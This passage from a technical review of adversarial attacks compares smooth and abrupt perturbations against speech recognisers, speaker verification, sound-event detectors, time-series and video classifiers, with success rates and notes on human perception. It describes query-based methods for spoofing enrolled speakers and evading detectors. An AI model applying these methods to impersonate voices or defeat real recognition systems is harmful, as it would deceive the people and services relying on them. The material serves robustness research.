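SMACK changes prosody, which is the rhythm, pitch and loudness of speech. These vary over syllables and words, so the attack has much coarser control than one that can adjust every audio sample. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a sentence is spoken in three moods, and the word "tell" lasts 167 milliseconds when the speaker sounds angry, 186 when happy and 225 when sad.

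A generative model speaks the sentence again with different prosody. It takes the text, the original recording and a list of prosody settings, and it keeps a separate description of the speaker's voice fixed. The attacker can't see inside the target system, so the search for good settings relies on queries:

1. Generate many versions of the sentence with different settings, and submit each one.
2. Score each version by how close its transcript is to the attacker's phrase, in spelling and in pronunciation, and by its predicted quality.
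3. Keep the best versions, combine and alter their settings, and sometimes insert or delete settings so that the list can change length.
4. Once a version comes close, refine its settings with a gradient estimated from queries, much as StyleFool does with pixels.

For speaker recognition, the score depends on the system's confidence in each enrolled speaker. The attack also has to estimate the confidence threshold for accepting a voice, which it does by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

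The attack succeeded against all five speech recognisers, at rates from 79.7 percent for CMU Sphinx to 90.6 percent for iFlytek, with Google's and Microsoft's commercial services in between. It took 1,157 queries on average, while an older attack that perturbs individual samples needed 9,620 on a subset of the same tasks. The attack worked best when the target phrase resembled the original, but it could also turn "Like who" into "What's wrong", although the two phrases have no similar speech sounds. Against speaker recognition systems, each with five people enrolled, it needed an average of 848 queries to pass as a chosen one of them.

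These results show that changes on the scale of syllables are enough to control a transcript, but not that the perturbation is smooth in the sense used for video. If the new version starts a word 50 milliseconds late, the difference between the two recordings, δ, contains the word at its new position and a sign-reversed copy at its old one. δ is therefore about as loud as the speech itself and changes about as quickly. SMACK is closer to the video attacks that restyle the scene, because the result sounds coherent even though δ is large and irregular.

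Yu and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the prosody changed, but they did test spoken commands of different lengths. Attacks targeting "open the door" succeeded every time, with a predicted quality of 3.46, while those targeting "make a credit card payment" succeeded 80 percent of the time, with a predicted quality of 2.95. They attribute the lower quality to the longer list of settings that a longer command requires. If a longer list lets the prosody change more often within the sentence, then difficult targets need faster changes.

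Coarse changes have a practical advantage when the sound is played through a loudspeaker. With a phone 50 centimetres away as the microphone, SMACK succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, against 23.6 and 33.7 percent for two attacks that perturb individual samples. At 2 metres, SMACK succeeded 30.4 percent of the time and the others 4.7 and 12.8 percent. Speech recognisers correctly transcribed only 56.7 percent of unaltered clips at that distance. Yu and colleagues think that echoes and noise disrupt fine perturbations more than they disrupt prosody, which seems likely.

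### Smoothness seen in a plot

Hussain and colleagues list "temporal smoothness" as a feature of the perturbations in SoundBreak. They built one ten-second perturbation for all videos and repeated it to fill longer soundtracks. The attack starts from a recording of ringing bells and adjusts it with full access to the model. Of the six objectives they tried, the most effective single objective maximizes the difference between the audio encoder's outputs for the original and perturbed sound.

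Hussain and colleagues judged the smoothness from waveform plots and didn't measure it. None of the objectives penalises change over time. They reduced the sampling rate to make the plots clearer, which also hides fast changes. They attribute the smoothness to the bell recording, but a bell is an odd example of a slowly changing sound because, as they point out, it starts with a sharp strike before fading gradually.

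The perturbations are also loud. In the encoder attack, the perturbation has about 1.5 times the energy of the original sound, and in the combined attack about 4 times. Hussain and colleagues say the encoder attack has low perceptual distortion, partly because it scores well on a measure that compares spectrograms as if they were images. Listeners would easily hear an added sound with more energy than the recording, although they might accept a bell in the background as part of the scene.

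Loudness alone doesn't explain the wrong answers. A perturbation trained to directly lower the probability of the correct answer had about 14 times the energy of the original, but after the same number of training rounds it changed only 10.3 percent of the answers. Hussain and colleagues don't report how the unaltered bell recording affects the model, which would show how much the optimisation adds.

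The encoder perturbation also ruined 97.4 percent of the transcripts from Whisper, a speech recogniser that was not used to build it. Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion. Their figures only loosely support this, because the combined perturbation is louder but ruined just 66.9 percent. These results are weak evidence about slow perturbations because the sounds are so loud and any mistranscription counts as success.

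### Classifiers of sounds

The attack by Su and colleagues edits a detector's output for a chosen few seconds. It can insert a sound that isn't there, such as an alarm, or remove one that is, such as a door opening. A crude attack might achieve this but also change the output for the rest of the recording, which an operator could notice. Su and colleagues therefore minimise

L_adv + α · L_pre

The first term falls as the output for the target sound during the target seconds approaches what the attacker wants. The second term grows when anything else in the output changes, including the output for other sounds during those seconds. The second term's weight, α, is 10 for CRNN, an older network, and 50 for ATST-SED, a transformer. The perturbation is zero outside the target seconds.

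A standard attack that perturbs the whole clip changed more of the target output than the restricted attack did, 91.3 percent on CRNN and 99.1 percent on ATST-SED. It also changed 12.2 and 3.6 percent of the rest of the output, compared with 5.2 and 0.7 percent for the restricted attack. An older attack that perturbs only part of the clip, without the second term, changed 76.7 and 50.9 percent of the target output. Restricting the perturbation to a few seconds therefore makes the attack less successful, but a suitable objective can recover much of the loss.

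The restricted attack also appears to produce better sound, with a signal-to-noise ratio 7.2 decibels higher than the whole-clip attack on CRNN and 4.2 decibels higher on ATST-SED. Most or all of this difference may arise because the ratio averages noise over the whole clip. Three seconds of noise scores 5.2 decibels better than equally loud noise that fills a ten-second clip, and 9.2 decibels better than noise that fills a 25-second clip. During the target seconds, the restricted perturbation may be about as loud as the whole-clip one.

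This perturbation isn't slow in either sense. It begins and ends abruptly, and an iterated gradient attack sets each sample independently of its neighbours. Su and colleagues don't report testing a version that fades in and out, though that would be a simple change. A truly slow perturbation would suit this task badly, because it would have to begin well before the target seconds and continue after them without changing the detector's output outside those seconds.

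A pulse of a few milliseconds is the opposite extreme. With 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, it would reach only about three frames of the spectrogram. It would also spread its energy across a wide range of frequencies, so the attacker would have little control over what changes. A pulse might pass for a click or a bang, but inserting a three-second alarm would probably take a series of pulses. The perturbations of Su and colleagues last two or three seconds, so their results don't show what a single pulse can do.

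Abdoli and colleagues show that one fixed perturbation can fool classifiers of sounds on most recordings. Their main method minimises the sound pressure level of the perturbation, which depends on its average energy:

SPL(v) = 20 log₁₀ √((1/N) Σ vₙ²)

Here v is the perturbation and N is its number of samples. Shuffling the samples into random order leaves this value unchanged, so the objective favors neither slow nor abrupt perturbations. These classifiers take in the waveform directly and have no fixed spectrogram stage to discard low frequencies, so they would be a natural place to test perturbations that change slowly from sample to sample.

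### Hiding under the recording

Many audio attacks hide the perturbation through psychoacoustic masking rather than by making it change slowly. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible while it plays and for a short time before and after. A psychoacoustic model estimates how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before people hear it, and the attacker keeps the perturbation below that threshold.

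Keeping a perturbation below the masking threshold can conflict with making it change slowly, because the threshold rises and falls with the recording. Suppose the threshold is 40 decibels higher during a vowel than in the pause that follows. A hidden perturbation can have 100 times the amplitude during the vowel, but it must then drop sharply. A perturbation of constant loudness has to stay below the threshold in the pause, so during the vowel it can use at most 1% of the amplitude that masking allows.

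Xu's method eases this conflict. In it, a constant perturbation acts like a fixed equaliser setting, so the sound it adds gets louder and quieter with the voice.

Masking also limits how often attacks succeed. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an earlier masking attack on an x-vector network that succeeded about 73 percent of the time at its best quality, a PESQ of 4.23. Their own attack, FoolHD, had a higher success rate and a higher PESQ, although it uses a simpler model of hearing instead of a masking threshold. A small network alters the recording, and its loss compares the spectrum of each short frame with the original, using features that approximate how people perceive pitch and loudness. Replacing this comparison with mean squared error left the success rate at 99.9 percent but cut the PESQ from 4.37 to 1.44.

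FoolHD's loss compares each frame only with its own original, so it doesn't penalize changes in the perturbation between frames. Its PESQ is still much higher than that of Silence-the-Mimic with the smoothness penalty. The two attacks target different networks and use different sampling rates, so the gap isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but FoolHD's result shows that an attack on a speaker classifier can score very well for quality without a smoothness constraint. Differences in quality also depend on the measure used. The basic iterative method had a PESQ of only 3.36 on the same network as FoolHD, but on a measure trained on human judgements of similarity, where lower is better, it scored 1.05 against FoolHD's 0.97, a small gap compared with the variation between recordings.

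## What does an attacker lose by giving up abrupt changes?

An attacker who gives up abrupt changes usually fools fewer inputs with a perturbation of the same size. Two experiments test this fairly directly. Adding a smoothness penalty to an attack on 128 time series datasets lowered its success rate on almost all of them. On four video classifiers, forcing the perturbation to stay constant lowered the fooling ratio by 6.5 to 25 percentage points. Audio has no equivalent test, and in the nearest one, Xu's voice-cloning experiment, the target was probably too easy to reveal a large loss.

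### Eight steps of a linear model

Smooth perturbations are a subset of the perturbations within a given size limit. The best smooth attack can therefore equal the best unconstrained attack but never beat it. Real attacks rarely find the best perturbation, so a smooth attack can still beat a particular unconstrained one in an experiment.

A linear model shows what the attacker's loss depends on. Suppose a perturbation over eight time steps raises the score of a wrong label by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₈δ₈, where each gradient value g is +1 or −1 and each δ lies between −ε and +ε. An attacker who can make abrupt changes sets each δ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of its g, which raises the score by 8ε. A smooth attacker has the same size limit but can change δ by at most ε/2 from one step to the next.

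| Signs of the gradient | Unconstrained | Steps of at most ε/2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | 8ε | 8ε | 8ε |
| + + + + − − − − | 8ε | 6ε | 0 |
| + + − − + + − − | 8ε | 3.5ε | 0 |
| + − + − + − + − | 8ε | 2ε | 0 |

When the sign changes once, halfway through, the smooth attacker can use ε, ε, ¾ε, ¼ε and then the same values negated in reverse order, for a total of 6ε. When the sign alternates, the total is (δ₁ − δ₂) + (δ₃ − δ₄) + (δ₅ − δ₆) + (δ₇ − δ₈). Each difference is at most ε/2, so the total is at most 2ε.

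A larger perturbation can make up for the loss in some cases. If the attacker keeps the same limit on steps but allows a size of up to 1.75ε, a straight ramp from 1.75ε to −1.75ε recovers the full 8ε in the second row. Pony and colleagues made this kind of trade with their juggling clip. In the last row, extra size doesn't help, because the limit on steps alone holds the total to 2ε.

A weaker effect doesn't always lower the fooling ratio, because the label changes once the score passes some threshold. The smooth attacker succeeds in all four rows if the threshold is 1.5ε, but fails in the last two if it is 5ε.

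The table is only a rough guide, because neural networks aren't linear and their gradients change as the perturbation grows. It suggests that an attacker should lose little by keeping the perturbation smooth when the network responds in much the same way to the same change at neighbouring time steps, and a lot when the response keeps reversing from one step to the next.

### Smooth and unsmoothed attacks on 128 datasets

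Pialla and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, because their Gradient Method and Smooth Gradient Method differ only in the total variation penalty. They ran both attacks on the test series of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification. The target was InceptionTime, the most accurate deep network on that archive when it appeared in 2019.

The unsmoothed attack had a higher success rate than the smooth attack on almost every dataset. Pialla and colleagues plot the rates as one dot per dataset and don't give averages, so the typical size of the difference is unclear. The only exact figure they give for the smooth attack is an 82.9 percent success rate on a separate dataset of about 20,000 digits that people wrote in the air.

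They also varied the weight of the smoothness penalty on two datasets, Beef and Car. The attack fooled fewer series as they increased that weight, and more series as they loosened the penalty on size. They recommend tuning both weights separately for each dataset.

Pialla and colleagues think sawtooth patterns and spikes help an attack succeed, so an attack that avoids them must do worse. The linear example supports this for sawtooth patterns. They add that smooth perturbations are sometimes too weak to change the label, particularly when the classes are very distinct or the original series are smooth.

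Part of the loss may simply come from smaller perturbations. The smooth attack keeps the full penalty on size and adds a second penalty on any perturbation that varies over time, which may lead the optimiser to make the perturbation smaller. Comparing attacks at equal size would separate the effect of size from that of smoothness. The smooth perturbation isn't always smaller, though. On one Beef series where every attack fooled the classifier, it had the largest Euclidean norm.

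The smooth attack succeeded about as often as the basic iterative method, which ran for 1,000 rounds with a limit of 0.1, and its perturbations had a lower Euclidean norm on most datasets. It succeeded slightly more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small δ that produces a chosen wrong label. Switching from either of these to the smooth method therefore causes little or no loss in success rate, so the choice of attack can matter as much as the smoothness. *SWAP* (2023), which proposes another attack on time series, nevertheless says that smoothing lowers the success rate.

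Some of the attack's successes may not be real, because the perturbation may have changed the true class of the series. A person can confirm that a perturbed photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but few people could do the same for a plotted sensor reading. Pialla and colleagues therefore checked about twenty datasets with a simple classifier that gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour, measured by dynamic time warping. On most datasets, the classifier usually gave the same label before and after the attack. On three, it put all the perturbed series into a single class, which suggests that the attack had changed what the series represented. Fooling a network on those three datasets is therefore weaker evidence that the network is flawed.

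### What smoothing gains against a detector

In return for the lower success rate, the attacker might hope to avoid detection. Pialla and colleagues tested this by training a small convolutional network on each dataset to tell perturbed series from originals. They trained on 80 percent of the series and tested on the other 20 percent. Half the series were perturbed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

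| Attack | Detector's accuracy | Rank for smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 61.99% | 5 (least smooth) |
| Gradient Method, clipped | 56.97% | 2 |
| Gradient Method | 56.50% | 4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 55.70% | 3 |
| Smooth Gradient Method | 54.53% | 1 (smoothest) |

The smooth attack was the hardest to detect and the basic iterative method the easiest, with a 7.5-point gap in the detector's accuracy. However, those two attacks differ in far more than smoothness. Adding the smoothness penalty to the Gradient Method, with nothing else changed, lowered the detector's accuracy by only 2 points.

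Ease of detection doesn't follow the order of smoothness in the middle rows either. The clipped Gradient Method ranked second for smoothness but was the second easiest to detect, and the detector did slightly better on it than on the unclipped version. Clipping leaves flat stretches at the limit, which may be easy for a network to learn.

This detector was weak against every attack, and Pialla and colleagues note that a deeper network might do better. They conclude that smooth perturbations are better at fooling deep classifiers as well as people, which is a strong claim to base on 2 points without error margins. Against this detector, an attacker who uses smooth perturbations has a lower success rate on nearly every dataset and avoids detection only slightly better, because even the roughest attack often went unnoticed.

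### One pattern for all the frames

For video, the best evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues, who ran the iterated gradient attack with and without requiring the perturbation to be the same in every frame. They used the same 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos as in their flicker tests and capped every change at 4 brightness levels out of 255. Requiring a constant perturbation raised accuracy under attack from 0.3 to 17.9 percent on I3D and from 2.3 to 27.5 percent on SlowFast.

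They also tried a third version, which computes a perturbation for each frame separately, as if it were the only frame under attack, and then puts the frames together. These are the fooling ratios for all three:

| Network | Unconstrained | Computed frame by frame | Constant | Loss from constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 99.7% | 99.0% | 82.1% | 17.6 points |
| SlowFast | 97.7% | 94.3% | 72.5% | 25.2 points |
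| ir-CSN | 91.7% | 88.2% | 73.4% | 18.3 points |
| X3D | 98.2% | 97.6% | 91.7% | 6.5 points |

Hwang and colleagues take the results as evidence that patterns over time matter to an attack, but the third version suggests that coordinating the patterns across frames matters much less than giving each frame its own. The attack lost at most 3.5 points when it computed each frame's pattern separately, so most of the loss in the constant version comes from using one pattern for frames with different content.

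The losses in the last column also give a rough upper limit on how much an attacker loses by changing the perturbation slowly. Every constant perturbation is also a slow one, so the best slow perturbation is at least as good as the best constant one. If the attacks came close to their best possible results, the best slow perturbation of this size would lose no more than 25 points on SlowFast and 6.5 on X3D, and probably less. Hwang and colleagues didn't test any perturbations between constant and unconstrained.

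As on UCF101, a constant pattern probably works this well because a network can often recognise the action from a single frame. When Hwang and colleagues removed all motion by replacing each video with copies of one of its frames, the networks still classified 62 to 69 percent of the videos correctly. The attack may lose the least on X3D because X3D takes 16 frames while the other networks take 32, so one pattern has fewer frames to cover.

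These numbers depend on the size limit. At 4 brightness levels, the unconstrained attack fooled I3D on nearly every video, so it had little room to improve. A tighter limit could widen the gap between the constant and unconstrained versions, and a looser one would close it.

They also depend on spatial detail. The constant pattern could still set every pixel in the frame separately, whereas a fixed tint has only three numbers. The closest evidence on tints comes from still images, where Dabouei and colleagues blurred perturbations so heavily that they were close to uniform colour shifts. These perturbations fooled a network on more than half the pictures of birds but almost none of those of cars. A fixed tint over a video might therefore work on some actions and fail completely on others.

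An attacker who doesn't know where a clip starts may lose little or nothing by using a constant pattern. In Li and colleagues' live-stream experiments, the constant pattern did about as well as the circular one on two of three activities. Hwang and colleagues' comparison assumes that the attacker controls the whole clip, which gives the unconstrained attack its full advantage.

### Attacking only a few frames

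Some attackers do the opposite and put the whole perturbation into a few frames. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, penalised the sum over frames of each frame's Euclidean norm:

‖E‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂

Eₜ is the perturbation of frame t. This penalty can push a whole frame's perturbation to zero, just as an absolute penalty can for single values, so the attack concentrates on the frames where it is most useful. Wei and colleagues also controlled the exact number of perturbed frames with a mask that blocks changes to all the others.

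Their targets were recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry a memory from one to the next. The table shows results on 40-frame clips from UCF101:

| Frames perturbed | Fooling ratio | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

An attacker who leaves 32 of the 40 frames untouched still fools the network every time, but needs a much larger perturbation. The attack works because the network's memory carries the perturbation's effect into the untouched frames. The effect eventually fades, and in one example the network labeled the last four frames correctly again. Wei and colleagues also found that networks with longer memory were easier to fool.

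Newer convolutional networks have no such memory, but a single frame can be enough to fool them too. In an earlier paper from the same group as the constant-pattern test, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, ran the iterated gradient attack on one frame at a time in 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos. They then attacked only the most vulnerable position, and compared the results with the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues:

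| Network | Peak of 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

The vulnerable positions follow from how each network processes a clip. The first layer of this version of I3D combines five frames at a time, with an average weight of 0.10 on the fifth and 0.03 or less on each of the others. Two successive layers each skip every other position, so only every fourth frame gets the large weight. SlowFast has two branches, one that uses all 32 frames and one that uses only every fourth frame. The eight frames that both branches use are the vulnerable ones. The tested version of ir-CSN treats its frames more evenly and is most vulnerable at the start and end of the clip.

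An attacker can also find these positions without inspecting the layers, by adding random noise to one frame at a time. Hwang and colleagues needed only 100 clips to do this. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) describes an earlier attack that uses only the network's top label and its probability. It removes the perturbation from one frame at a time and checks the probability of the wrong label. If the probability stays high, the frame wasn't important, and the attack can leave it clean.

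With changes capped at 4 brightness levels, perturbing one frame fooled I3D 95 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the constant pattern on all 32 frames. The one-frame attack also fooled SlowFast and ir-CSN more often. The comparison is loose, because the constant pattern was tested only on videos that four networks had all classified correctly, and those may be harder to fool. Averaged over 32 frames, the one-frame perturbation has a thickness of at most an eighth of a brightness level and a roughness of at most a quarter, whereas the constant pattern can have a thickness of up to 4 levels but has no roughness.

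An attack can exploit a few very sensitive frames without changing abruptly. In the linear example, suppose the fourth step has a gradient of 8 and the others have zero. An unconstrained attacker can perturb that step alone and gain 8ε. A smooth attacker can raise the perturbation over two steps to a peak of ε at the fourth, lower it over the next two, and also gain 8ε. The smooth perturbation is larger in total, but its peak and effect are the same. The abrupt attack therefore needs less total perturbation, but smoothness weakens the attack only if the neighbouring frames have gradients of the opposite sign.

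Hwang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how neighbouring frames respond, having moved the perturbation made for one frame to another and measured how often it still worked. On I3D and ir-CSN, it transferred relatively well to adjacent frames, which is what a slow perturbation would need. On SlowFast it did not, because one branch never receives most of the adjacent frames. SlowFast also lost the most under the constant constraint, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern. A useful test would fade a perturbation in and out around the vulnerable frame and compare it with the one-frame attack at the same peak.

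### Making neighbouring frames look different to a network

Other attacks are designed to break temporal consistency so that they transfer better to networks the attacker can't inspect. Consistency here refers to features, the internal numbers that a network computes from each frame, so the results provide little evidence about the roughness of δ.

A perturbation δ can change abruptly in pixels but smoothly in a network's features, or the reverse. If a fine speckle pattern moves sideways by one pixel per frame, δ can change sharply at every fixed pixel, yet a convolutional network may compute almost the same features each time because it tolerates small shifts. A network can also amplify a small change in δ into a large change in features, which is what makes adversarial perturbations possible. An attack could therefore, in principle, give neighbouring frames very different features while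 changing δ only slightly.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, built universal perturbations for video using only still photographs and an image classifier. Their loss has two parts:

Σₖ Sim(F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ)) + Σⱼ Sim(F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ))

F gives the classifier's features and Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The first part makes the features of the perturbed photograph x + δₙ differ from those of the original, with four random noise patterns η added to the original to prevent overfitting. The second part makes them differ from the features of the same photograph under the perturbations for the frames one and two steps away. Minimising both gives a 32-frame perturbation, which the attacker repeats for longer videos. Its peak is 16 levels, four times the limit in the constant-pattern test.

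Kim and colleagues tested the resulting attack on six video networks. On Kinetics-400 it succeeded 79.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 65.9 percent for I2V-UAP, a universal version of an older attack that also uses an image classifier. On UCF101 the averages were 52.0 and 30.5 percent. The advantage on Kinetics-400 varied with the image classifier, from 21 percentage points with VGG16 to 5 with SqueezeNet.

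The rates seem to include videos that the networks would have mislabelled anyway, since the weakest attacks on UCF101 scored about the same as the networks' normal error rates. If they do, ordinary mistakes account for up to 29 points of the average on Kinetics-400, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the two attacks.

Inconsistency explains only part of the gap, because the older attack also lacks the random noise. But Kim and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, comparing neighbouring frames worked noticeably better than adding more noise. They also found that repeating two frames of the perturbation worked about as well as using all 32. Any pixel that differs between those two frames then alternates on every frame, the fastest change possible, so this version is probably not smooth. The 32-frame perturbation also worked equally well when shifted by up to 8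 frames, so a perturbation doesn't have to be smooth to tolerate timing errors.

A more recent attack benefited less from the same idea. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems built on openly available video models, using only the open model to compute the perturbation. Their loss has three terms. The first increases the distance between the original and perturbed features. The second, a contrastive term, makes each perturbed frame harder to match with its own original among all the other frames. The third, the temporal term, pushes the features of adjacent frames apart.

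They measured each term's contribution on temporal action detection, the task of finding when actions start and end in a long video. The numbers are the detectors' mean average precision, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the precision was about 50 percent. The columns show two versions of the iterated gradient method.

| Terms in the loss | Basic version | Version with momentum |
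|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 10.98 | 9.93 |
| Distance and temporal | 9.90 | 9.07 |
| Distance and contrastive | 4.00 | 1.42 |
| All three | 3.32 | 1.23 |

The temporal term lowers precision by 0.2 to 1.1 points, while the contrastive term lowers it by 6.6 to 8.5. Most of the gain comes from the contrastive term, although Lu and colleagues stress the role of temporal dynamics in transfer. The contrastive term also compares different frames, so it too may disturb consistency somewhat.

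Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) improved transfer by doing nearly the reverse in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, where they attacked networks that classify events from video and sound together. The formula for their temporal invariance attack minimises how much the average feature value varies over time. They explain that the goal is a perturbation that is consistent across frames and targets features that don't change, although their introduction describes the attack as "introducing inconsistencies across consecutive frames".

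On a dataset of musical performances, this attack succeeded 95.2 percent of the time on average across eight networks, compared with 85.1 percent for the best older attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of human action clips with sound, it beat one of the stronger older attacks by 15.7 points. The attack also scales, masks, blurs and mixes its inputs while computing the gradient, which may account for much of the improvement. In a separate test with a simpler attack, Zhang and colleagues found that hiding random stretches of the audio and video during the gradient computation raised transfer by up to 13.8 points. A perturbation that doesn't depend on particular moments may therefore transfer better, which would favour slow perturbations.

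So some attacks have improved transfer by making features less consistent over time, and others by making them more consistent. The researchers also changed other things in each case, and none of them report the roughness of δ. Adding a roughness penalty to Kim and colleagues' loss function would show whether their attack needs abrupt changes in the pixels or only in the features. There is even less evidence for sound, because Zhang and colleagues perturb the soundtrack and the picture together and don't report what the audio perturbation achieves alone.

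## Are slow changes harder for people to notice?

Slow changes in brightness are generally harder to see than fast ones at ordinary video frame rates. Slowness doesn't hide changes in colour in the same way, and it hides changes in sound mainly when listeners aren't expecting them. These predictions come from research on vision and hearing. The user studies in StyleFool, SMACK and RoVISQ don't test them, because none varies the speed of a perturbation.

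### Flicker in brightness and in colour

The classic measurements use a light whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The light's modulation is the amplitude of that wave as a fraction of the average brightness. De Lange (1958), in *Research into the Dynamic Nature of the Human Fovea-Cortex Systems with Intermittent and Modulated Light*, and Kelly (1961), in *Visual Responses to Time-Dependent Stimuli*, measured the smallest modulation that observers could see at each frequency.

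In bright light, observers were most sensitive to flicker at roughly 10 to 20 Hz, where they could detect a modulation of only about half a percent in Kelly's large, soft-edged field. At 1 or 2 Hz, the modulation had to be several times larger for them to see it. Sensitivity fell less at slow rates with de Lange's small patch of light, probably because observers could compare the patch with its steady surround. This matters for video because the room around a flickering screen is usually steady.

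A light that flickers faster than the fusion rate looks steady, however strong the flicker is. This rate is about 50 to 70 Hz in bright light and much lower in dim light. An attacker who edits a video at 25 frames a second can alternate its brightness at 12.5 Hz at most, which is far too slow to look steady. Within that range, slower brightness changes are usually harder to see.

A lamp that flickers faster than the fusion rate looks steady to people in the room, but the flicker can show up in a recording. If a camera takes 25 very short exposures a second, a 76 Hz flicker appears in the recording as a 1 Hz drift, which viewers could see.

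Colour follows a different pattern from brightness. Kelly and van Norren (1977), in *Two-band model of heterochromatic flicker*, studied lights that alternate between red and green. When the two colours are equally bright, observers are most sensitive to slow alternation, and the colours blend at rates where brightness flicker is still easy to see. Slowing a pure colour change from 8 Hz to 1 Hz would therefore probably make it more visible. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues can vary red, green and blue independently, so it changes both brightness and colour.

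On a typical display, light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power of 2.2, so one level out of 255 changes the brightness of a mid-grey area by about 1.7 percent. Compared roughly with these thresholds, a whole-frame flicker of one level could be visible on a blank grey screen at 10 Hz but invisible at 1 Hz. The pulse-detector attack of Speth and colleagues changed pixel values by at most one level and often ran near 1 Hz, so it was probably very hard to see.

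The single-video perturbations for I3D average 2.5 levels, or about 4 percent of the brightness of mid-grey if all three colours move together. At their typical rate of about 3 Hz, that is probably visible on a blank screen. But the movement and texture in real footage can hide flicker, so people may miss changes there that they would see on a blank screen.

### Gradual changes to a scene

Viewers can also miss changes far above these thresholds. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people photographs in which an object faded in, faded out or changed colour over 12 seconds. Viewers often missed changes that would have been obvious if they had happened at once. Gradual changes don't draw attention to their location as sudden ones do, so viewers have little reason to compare the picture with what they remember.

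*Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 2004) describes a similar effect with a series of images in which the viewpoint turned one degree at a time. People often mistook a very different view for the one they had started with.

Short clips limit how far an attacker can use this effect. If brightness shifts steadily by 20 percent over 12 seconds, it changes by 6 percent within an I3D clip and about 1 percent within a 16-frame clip, on top of a roughly constant offset.

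A slow change avoids the cue of sudden change, but viewers can still notice the final difference if they have something to compare it with. A white shirt that turns green looks wrong even if the change took a minute, and a picture that darkens looks dark beside an unaltered monitor. An attacker would not see this problem in the roughness score, because a brightness shift of half the full range over one minute, at 25 frames a second, has a roughness of only about 0.03 percent.

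### Slow fluctuation and low pitch

People are good at hearing slow fluctuations in loudness. Riesz (1928), in *Differential Intensity Sensitivity of the Ear for Pure Tones*, played two tones of nearly equal pitch, which together grow louder and quieter in regular beats. Listeners were most sensitive at about three beats a second.

Viemeister (1979), in *Temporal modulation transfer functions based upon modulation thresholds*, used noise instead of tones. When the noise ran continuously, listeners could detect a modulation of about 5 percent at slow rates, a difference of less than 1 decibel between the loudest and quietest moments. Their sensitivity stayed nearly constant up to tens of hertz and then declined. Slowing a loudness change from 40 Hz to 4 Hz would therefore make an attack little or no harder to hear.

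The sensation also changes with the rate. At a few hertz, listeners hear the loudness rise and fall, and this impression is strongest at about 4 Hz. Between roughly 20 and 300 Hz, the fluctuations merge into a harsh quality called roughness, which is strongest near 70 Hz. (This differs from the roughness of a perturbation.) Fastl (1982) measured the slow rise and fall in *Fluctuation strength and temporal masking patterns of amplitude-modulated broadband noise*, and Terhardt (1974) measured roughness in *On the perception of periodic sound fluctuations (roughness)*. Slowing a perturbation from 70 Hz to 4 Hz therefore removes the harshness but may make the sound seem to pulse.

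The loudness of speech rises and falls with the syllables, about four times a second. A perturbation that fluctuates at a similar rate may therefore go unnoticed under a voice but be easy to hear over a steady hum.

People can miss very gradual changes in sound, as they do in vision. In *Slow change deafness*, Neuhoff, Wayand and colleagues (2015) played continuous speech whose pitch shifted gradually by three semitones, a change in frequency of about 19 percent. Nearly half the listeners didn't notice. Far more noticed when the researchers warned them that something might change, so the shift was audible to people who listened for it. Someone on an ordinary phone call might therefore miss a perturbation that a trained reviewer would notice.

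Hearing is also less sensitive at low pitch, which helps hide a waveform perturbation that changes slowly from sample to sample. Under ISO 226, the international standard for equal loudness, the quietest audible tone has a sound pressure level of about 27 decibels at 100 Hz, 2 decibels at 1,000 Hz and −5 decibels at 4,000 Hz. A 100 Hz tone therefore needs about 40 times the amplitude of a 4,000 Hz tone to be audible.

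A first-difference penalty on the waveform happens to allow nearly the same ratio of amplitudes, about 36 at 16,000 samples a second, but the match holds only near the threshold of hearing. Once a low tone is audible, its loudness grows quickly with level, so a strong hum is easy to hear even though the waveform changes little from one sample to the next.

### The claim about thicker, smoother flicker

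Pony and colleagues judged their smoother but thicker juggling perturbation to be less noticeable from their own viewing, knowing which version they had built to be smooth. They posted the videos for readers to judge.

The flicker measurements make their claim plausible. If each perturbation is treated as a single oscillation, the thinner one runs at about 7.6 Hz and the thicker one at about 1.2 Hz. The thicker perturbation is 2.5 times as large, so it would be less visible if viewers were more than 2.5 times less sensitive to flicker at 1.2 Hz than at 7.6 Hz. Kelly's results suggest that this could be true of brightness flicker over a large area. It is less certain for a small picture on a screen, and probably false for a pure colour change.

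The attack's roughness penalties are also based on a judgement about what viewers see rather than on measurements of vision, and they treat brightness and colour changes of the same size and speed alike. A better penalty would separate the two and weight slow colour changes more heavily than the current penalties do.

### Three user studies

StyleFool and SMACK both include user studies. A third user study covers *RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023), an attack on video compression from the group behind NetFlick. The attack adds small perturbations to videos so that a neural compression system produces poor pictures or uses more data.

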